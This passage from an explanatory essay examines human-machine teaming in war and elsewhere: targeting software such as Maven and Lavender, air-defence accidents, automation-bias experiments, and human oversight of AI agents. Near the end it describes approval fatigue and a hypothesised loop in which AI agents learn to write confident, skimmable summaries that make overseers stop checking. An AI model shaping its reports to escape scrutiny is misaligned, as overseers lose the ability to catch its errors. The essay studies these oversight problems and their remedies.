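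Competition makes control even harder. As with automated trading, a firm has little reason to wait for approval from an employee merged with a machine once the employee no longer improves the result. Russell doesn't rule out the technology, but he remarks that people may have made a mistake earlier if they need brain surgery to survive their own inventions.

The philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether the person would survive the merger. In *Artificial You* (2019), she points out that nobody knows whether computer chips can support consciousness. If they can't, someone who gradually replaced the relevant parts of their brain with chips might go on talking normally while their experience faded. Even if chips can support consciousness, a person whose memories, character and ways of thinking changed enough might no longer be the same person. The merger would then have produced a successor who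 keeps up with AI, which is not what the original person wanted.

One answer is that people survive enormous changes between childhood and old age, and that an implant that leaves the brain intact replaces nothing. This is convincing for the N1, which lets its user move a cursor, but much less so for Kurzweil's version, in which most of a person's thinking takes place outside the brain. People therefore have to take Schneider's question more seriously the more a merger helps them keep pace.

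### Strengthening soldiers' bodies

Armed forces are also interested in changing the body, though mostly in more modest ways. In *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), the UK Ministry of Defence and its German partners suggest thinking of the person as a "platform", much like a ship or an aircraft. They consider drugs, gene editing, brain interfaces and exoskeletons, and argue that whoever best combines people and machines will have the advantage in war. The report is a study of future possibilities and presents no trial showing that augmented soldiers fight better.

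Tests of exoskeletons have had mixed results. Gregorczyk and colleagues (2010) had nine US Army participants walk with loads of 20, 40 and 55 kilograms, with and without a prototype that supported the lower body. Relative to body weight, they used 60% more oxygen when they wore it. The device took some of the load, but it was heavy and changed the way they walked. A lighter powered device did better in a test by Mooney, Rouse and Herr (2014), in which seven people carrying 23 kilograms used about 8% less energy with it than without it. Both studies tested short walks at a steady pace, so their results give little indication of how a soldier would manage when climbing a wall, diving for cover or carrying the device once its battery is flat.

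## Human-machine teaming in armed forces

Armed forces have connected people to machines mostly through screens and radios, much less through exoskeletons or implants. Missile crews have worked with automated air defences for decades. Software now helps military staffs find targets and draft plans, and uncrewed aircraft are beginning to fly with piloted ones. Much of this does not meet the National Academies committee's test for teaming, because most of the machines supply information or advice and have no role of their own. An air-defence system that can choose a target and fire comes closer, as does a drone that flies to a task by itself.

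### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call the steps from noticing a target to hitting it the "kill chain". As a simplified example, suppose US forces are looking for missile launchers, and a satellite photographs a depot with one parked outside. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, handles much of the middle of the chain. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

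| Step | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Takes the picture and marks a shape that looks like a launcher | An imagery specialist confirms or rejects it |
| Identify | Puts the picture beside other reports and the depot's entry in a database | An intelligence analyst decides what the depot is and who uses it |
| Nominate | Ranks the depot against other possible targets | A targeting officer decides whether it belongs on the list |
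| Match | Suggests a weapon and estimates damage to nearby buildings | A planner chooses the weapon and the time |
| Review | Displays the file | A lawyer checks that the strike would be lawful, and a commander approves or refuses it |
| Strike | Steers the missile to its coordinates | A crew launches it |
| Assess | Photographs the result | An analyst judges what the missile hit |

A person makes a decision at every step, but each decision depends on information from earlier steps. If a lawyer's file describes the target as a missile depot, the lawyer will judge the strike on that basis. British forces also use a policy adviser (Summers, 2026, *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*). The lawyer considers whether the strike would be legal, and the policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead, since a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn local people against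 the forces. Neither is responsible for checking that the target is a missile depot.

Summers argues that most earlier weapons only carried out a decision someone had already made, whereas targeting software helps to make the decision. The nearest precedent is automated air defence, which can complete an engagement without a person, but only within limits that people set beforehand. Two accidents with such systems led to official inquiries.

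### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew believed they were watching a fighter descend towards them. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the system's data tapes show a plane climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code throughout.

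According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the mistake began when the ship picked up a military identification signal from an aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and an operator attributed it to the plane that was taking off. The officer coordinating air defence also had the airliner's civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both kinds, so this did not seem to rule out a military plane. The officer then had a sailor look for the plane in the timetable of civilian flights. The sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the timetable crossed a time zone. The captain, Will Rogers, heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

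The crew then misread the plane's altitude, speed and bearing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported. The errors all fitted the label, and Rogers fired when the plane was nine miles away. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, concluded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that stress and fixation on the task had probably led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

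The inquiry largely cleared the machine, but its design had made the operators' work harder. The ship's large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. Operators had to read the altitude as a number on a smaller screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the findings and recommended better displays.

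The crew of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile and turned to other things seconds before the Vincennes fired. People could therefore read the data correctly, so the incident is not enough to conclude that the computer should have decided. The Sides was not in a gun battle, whereas the crew of the Vincennes were under fire and already had an explanation for what they saw.

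### The Patriot batteries

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also mistook a third friendly jet for a threat, and the jet's pilot bombed the battery's radar. The batteries shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Two of the 11 aircraft and missiles they shot down were therefore friendly, which matches the friendly-fire rate of 18% of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

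This time the machine made the first mistake. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to act, sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed that fault and found that the crew had followed procedure. But if crews treat the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, they cannot use the query to tell a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment from an attacker.

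The second shooting involved the difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that, after the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When the F/A-18 appeared to be a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it fired at the aircraft.

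The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, in which nobody would have time to consider each target. In 2003, however, Patriot faced few Iraqi missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The panel estimated that the 60 or so deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly plane. A system that misjudged one in a million of those observations would still be expected to make a few dangerous mistakes.

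SpaceNews reported that the board wanted operators to have more control and also blamed weak identification equipment and the failure to combine a battery's radar picture with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes a description of the identification problem as "not exactly a surprise", and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) calls the causes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

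In both accidents, a person or machine applied a wrong label early on, and the crew had no independent evidence strong enough to correct it before they fired. Giving people more or less control would not by itself have supplied that evidence, even though the two accidents seem to call for opposite remedies. On the Vincennes, people overrode good data, whereas in Iraq they let a bad classification through, possibly because of automation bias.

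### Machine-made battle plans

Air-defence crews have about a minute to decide, while staffs who plan operations usually have longer. The US Air Force has been testing whether AI can speed up planning in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DASH 3 took place in Las Vegas in 2025. Six industry teams and one Air Force team built planning tools, which American, Canadian and British operators tried in a simulated war.

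The tools produced "courses of action", sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. A bomber, for example, might approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and help against air defences. According to a press release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the machines produced such plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

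Taken at face value, these figures mean that a tool that needs a minute for each plan would produce 58 good ones in an hour, while a person would produce about one and a half. However, the release compares the best machine with typical people. The winner of seven competing teams would look better than average partly through luck, and the best human planners presumably did better than 48% too. The release does not give the number of plans or identify the judges. It also describes the machines as "up to 90% faster", which would mean just under two minutes where people took 19, so either the times or the percentage must be imprecise.

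DASH 3 has no score for people working with the machines, so it can't show synergy. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point. Somebody has to supply the other 20%, and the minute does not include that work. If checking and repairing a plan takes five minutes, one person can approve only 12 in an hour, however many the machine produces. The organisers saw no invented facts in the machines' output, which is encouraging. But the simulation could not fully model weather, so people had to announce closed airfields and delays manually. Planners in a real war would face many more such surprises.

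### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with pilots

The clearest military example of a machine with a role of its own is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed jet that flies with piloted aircraft. The US Air Force calls these jets collaborative combat aircraft. A pilot, or a controller in another plane, gives the drone a task such as scouting ahead, jamming radar or carrying extra missiles. Software flies the aircraft, so the person directs the mission without steering. The drones cost less than piloted fighters, and a force can send them where it would hesitate to send a crew.

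A NATO standard from 2002 distinguishes five levels of connection between a drone and the people working with it. The lowest is receiving the drone's data, and the highest is controlling it from launch to landing. Several aircraft may share the work. Boeing described a test in December 2025 in which its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built for Australia, destroyed a target drone with a missile. A piloted fighter found the target and shared its position, the Ghost Bat flew autonomously into place, and operators on a third aircraft authorised the shot.

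In 2026 these aircraft were starting to move from prototypes to regular service. The two designs competing for the US Air Force's first order, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force planned to spend more than $8.9 billion on the programme between 2025 and 2029 and to give the drones their own squadrons. In January 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Northrop Grumman and Kratos to develop its first operational version. China displayed four new designs at a parade in September 2025 and has also built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter. Analysts expect the second crew member to manage drones.

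The drones depend on radio links, which an enemy will try to jam. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, considers this a reason to keep crewed aircraft, which can carry on without a link. A drone that has lost contact can go home or continue by itself. If it needs permission to fire, jamming the link stops it from firing, so commanders in a serious war will be tempted to let it fire without permission.

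### Lavender in Gaza

Choosing which people to kill is much harder than targeting another aircraft, as in these tests. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Israel's army had used software to help choose people to kill. The journalist Yuval Abraham had interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender. It scored nearly every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

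The officers said the army had checked a sample by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time and then approved it for general use. After that, an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample was representative, roughly 3,700 of the names were wrong, and checking the target's sex could catch only those who were women.

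The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army's account and the testimony both describe software that gathers evidence on named people and an officer who then decides, but they conflict over how much that officer checked. The army's rules cannot settle this, because officers who are short of time could skip a required examination. The testimony comes from only six people, but they had direct experience of the work and their descriptions broadly agreed.

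### Maven and the war in Iran

American forces used software to choose targets on a larger scale when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude running inside it, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign included 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

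One thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but this interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Many people work at once. If 50 teams had divided the targets evenly and worked through the whole day, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners had also drawn up targets for the opening day before the war began, and missiles launched together arrive together however long their crews spent preparing. Review could also have taken less than 86 seconds per target, because a commander can approve a list of 200 targets with one signature.

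Preparing lists of proposed targets, including checking how each would serve the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to officials cited by the Los Angeles Times. This does not show how long anyone spent on a particular building. But people who spend hours assembling a list have some chance of noticing an odd entry, and that chance shrinks when software assembles it.

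### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters anonymously that the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images that anyone could buy showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. The officials said an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The site was entered into Maven under its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target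 for the first day.

Other reporting points to old information too. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, also citing the New York Times, adds that officers relied on satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. This is a little puzzling, because pictures from 2017 and 2018 did show it. Perhaps the officers used a different image, or nobody was looking for a school.

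AI's role in the mistake is less clear. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though investigators do not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The software may have done what the contract required while its users assumed that it did more. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags contradictions. It has reportedly caught some already, so software could have made the check that some staff wrongly believed Maven was making.

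Another explanation is that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though not compulsory, and officials are unsure whether one would have prompted a warning. The order for an overwhelming first strike also left less time to finalise targets.

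President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Soon after the strike, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) also raised the possibility that Iran had put military assets near civilians to shield those assets. Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That conclusion conflicts with the explanation that a missile aimed at a base next door missed.

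In a report published in September 2026, the UN experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said that its failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The US State Department gives the findings no credibility. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the experts could have said more to make a convincing case. A later section discusses who should answer for the deaths.

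The Pentagon's own investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published its report by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff they intended to hold the report until after that month's elections. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. Until the report is released, the public has only the UN's findings and what anonymous officials have chosen to tell reporters.

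On that evidence, the old database entry is the best-supported cause. It could have led to the same strike without any AI, as a wrong label did in 1988. Maven probably contributed less directly, by moving the entry quickly past people who might have questioned it and by letting some of them think it had already been checked. More time alone might not have saved the school, because the entry had been wrong for more than eight years.

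### The armed forces' case and its difficulties

Commanders' main argument for using AI is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If an opponent's missiles arrive in minutes, a staff that needs 19 minutes to make a plan may never use it. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the development work behind DASH 3, says machines can also explore many plans at once, which gives commanders alternatives if the first one fails. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant, hopes that AI will free time for "the human aspects of warfare". The simplest argument for drones is that no pilot is aboard to be killed.

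These are serious arguments, and the first is hard for any armed force to ignore if its rivals accept it. But speed is valuable only if it serves a useful purpose. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping in November. Maven had helped commanders decide what to hit next, but the war's outcome depended more on whether the strikes would achieve anything.

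Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian deaths, says such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing military tasks can make those errors faster. Lewis is less concerned about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterwards, because without such checks nobody can tell if the tools are helping. He adds that armed forces rarely ask for software that prevents civilian harm, so companies rarely build it. Palantir introduced its new checking feature after the strike on the school, which supports his view.

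RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, cautions against assuming that machines which do well elsewhere will fit easily into military units. AI can drive through city traffic and write fluent text, but soldiers in the best small units know each other so well that they can recognise a comrade in the dark by outline and gait, and the best staffs learn over time how their commander thinks. RAND expects the Army to borrow from civilian experience of working with machines, but to have to adapt it considerably.

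This kind of familiarity takes months or years to develop, and current American policy makes it harder. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry object that this leaves too little time to find out how a model fails, and that operators will either trust it too much or learn to work around it. There is a good reason for the policy, since a force that waits a year will be using a much weaker model than it could. But each new model may fail in different situations from the last, so a staff that has just learned when to doubt its software has to learn again.

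## Human control over machine decisions

Armed forces that use targeting software often tell critics that a person approves each strike. Hospitals say much the same about diagnoses, and software companies about the actions of AI agents. These assurances are reassuring to the extent that the person giving approval actually makes the decision.

### When approval amounts to a decision

Suppose a welfare office uses a program that looks for fraud and recommends stopping people's benefits, but payments stop only if a case officer approves. The program flags a woman whose records show two addresses. She is innocent. She is staying with her sister because her flat burned down, and she has written to the office to explain. To decide whether to stop her money, the officer needs information, time, competence and a real power to refuse.

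An officer without information sees a name, a risk score and two buttons. The letter is in another system, so nothing on the screen gives him a reason to refuse. Military lawyers also lack information when a file repeats an outdated label for a building. An officer without time has the whole file, but he must get through 300 cases in seven and a half hours, or one every 90 seconds, and the letter is on page 31. An officer without competence reads the letter but doesn't know that the rules allow a temporary second address. An officer without power sees the mistake but approves anyway, because every refusal needs a manager's signature and counts against her monthly target.

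In all four offices a person approved, but the woman would have lost her money whether or not she was guilty. This suggests that an approval is a decision only if a good reason to refuse would have changed it. A high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that an officer fails this test. If the program is wrong about one claimant in 1,000, an excellent officer will approve the other 999.

### Tracking and tracing

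The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a theory based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. On their account, an agoraphobic who can't go outside to help someone in danger lacks this control, because he sees a reason to act but the process that governs his behaviour doesn't respond to it.

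Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people and machines together. Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If a commander uses a sensor to check for children near a target, the sensor tracks their presence only if it would report children when they were there and not when they weren't. A system can have a good record without tracking the relevant facts. One image classifier successfully distinguished wolves from huskies, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud program that flags everyone with two addresses might have a similar flaw.

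The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the commanders are accountable for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

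Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control. Conversely, a weapon that picks its own targets could in principle be under control if the commander who launched it understood it well and used it only where it would respond properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that the weapons and training of their day were good enough for this in an unpredictable battle. Designers can also simplify a machine's surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lane if they cope badly with cyclists.

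Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still controls it. The theory also leaves open whose reasons the system should track, and how reliably. The fraud program may respond to the reasons of a minister who wants to cut spending, while claimants think it is out of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about the relevant values will also disagree about control. Designers have to settle whose reasons count, and how reliably the system must track them, before they can test whether it meets the first condition.

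### Automation bias

A person can have information, time, competence and power and still fail to use them. One reason is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission when they follow a machine's bad advice despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a classic experiment that they published in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The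 students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. Skitka's report to NASA gives the average results:

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid missed | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

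The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid still improved their overall score, because they gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about six on the unannounced ones. An engine fire and a routine radio call count equally in that score, so whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on which events the students missed.

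The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, so the problem may have come less from trusting the aid than from no longer regarding the gauges as their job.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In another simulation that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although five other indicators could have shown them there was no fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

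### Soldiers and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified military aircraft. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail, practised five times, and then classified ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice that was randomly right or wrong and was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

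With AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a moderate amount and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

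*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later tested people who were better at the task. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages seem to be of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjustment for other differences, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

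This is encouraging and suggests that training may help, although the cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The experiment also made independent judgment easier, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas targeting software usually presents its recommendation first. It didn't test omissions, and no participants were severely sleep-deprived or under fire.

### Doctors who saw wrong advice

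In the summer of 2025, a trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors, and the rest had error-free advice available. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

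Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't lower scores on the second group's three cases with sound advice, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Because no group worked without AI, some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, and the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better by themselves.

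An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. A clinic would soon stop using an AI that was wrong on 30% of cases, but one that was wrong on 1% might leave its users even less prepared to reject a wrong suggestion. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies.

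Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI advice with a convincing explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. Expertise helps, but how much varies between experiments, and the Pakistani doctors' training did not fully protect them from bad advice.

### Approving what AI agents do

Supervising an AI agent is harder than accepting or rejecting a single suggestion, as a radiologist might. The agent may ask permission to run a command, edit a file or send a message, and then ask again a minute later. After enough harmless requests, people stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anchoring adds to the problem, because people are more likely to agree with a proposed answer if they see it before forming their own.

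Vigilance is also hard to maintain when there is rarely anything to find. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000. A person doing the same job, reviewing one decision every ten seconds for eight hours a day, would find one to block about every 16 working days, and few people could stay alert for that long.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents also makes people worse at overseeing them. Overseers need to understand the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. They get less practice at all of these as the agent does more, so the people best placed to step in gradually become less able to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals,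 and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will check even less.

Decades of automation research support the first part of this argument. The claim that overseeing AI agents wears down the overseer has less direct support, because much of the recent evidence comes from people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and report no experiment demonstrating it.

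They propose six groups of remedies, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents:

| Group | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's | Anchoring |
| Decision design | The agent submits a finished batch of work instead of asking about every step | Approval fatigue |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the overseer catches | Unnoticed loss of attention |
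| Training and exercises | The overseer regularly does the work without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Tiredness |
| Role design | Nobody oversees work whose approval benefits them | Incentives to approve |

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies with 144 students. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Working in pairs did not help either. Students who were taught about errors of commission and omission followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the teaching had no effect on omissions. Reminders are therefore probably too weak, and remedies that change the task itself seem more promising.

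Planted errors are the most useful of the proposals because they measure how often an overseer catches mistakes, which a log of approvals can't show. Many are needed, since an overseer who catches 12 out of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, including the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reply may be too pessimistic where people quickly learn whether they were right, as the quiz players did with their AI teammates, but many overseers never find out.

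Mitchell and colleagues consider clearer explanations and better records necessary. Unlike those who think these will solve the problem, they point out that a tired overseer may not read them and that an explanation can itself anchor the overseer's judgment. An interface also cannot compensate for a manager who rewards quick approval.

The third view is that well-aligned AI will not need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training AI on people's preferences may reward the agreeable, confident style that makes people stop checking. A more modest version, that other machines might do most of the overseeing, is harder to answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, and Anthropic's monitors already work on a scale that no human staff could match. People would then have to oversee the monitors,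 so they would have fewer decisions to review, but each one would be harder to understand.

### Rules on human control

The United States relies on Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The department revised it in 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cited that version as American policy in May 2026. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a person to approve each target. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander who sets a missile battery to fire automatically during a heavy attack could comply. This flexibility has a good military reason, but it makes the rule hard for outsiders to enforce, and the Pentagon can change the policy without Congress.

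Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific, though the Act exempts military systems. The article covers "high-risk" civilian uses, which include deciding who receives public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act also requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under these rules, the welfare officer should have the information, competence and power to oversee the system, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind largely leave open whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements.

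Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than individuals, but they watched the same screen together, and independent checks may work better. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare decisions.

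No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 a review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed any binding commitment, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

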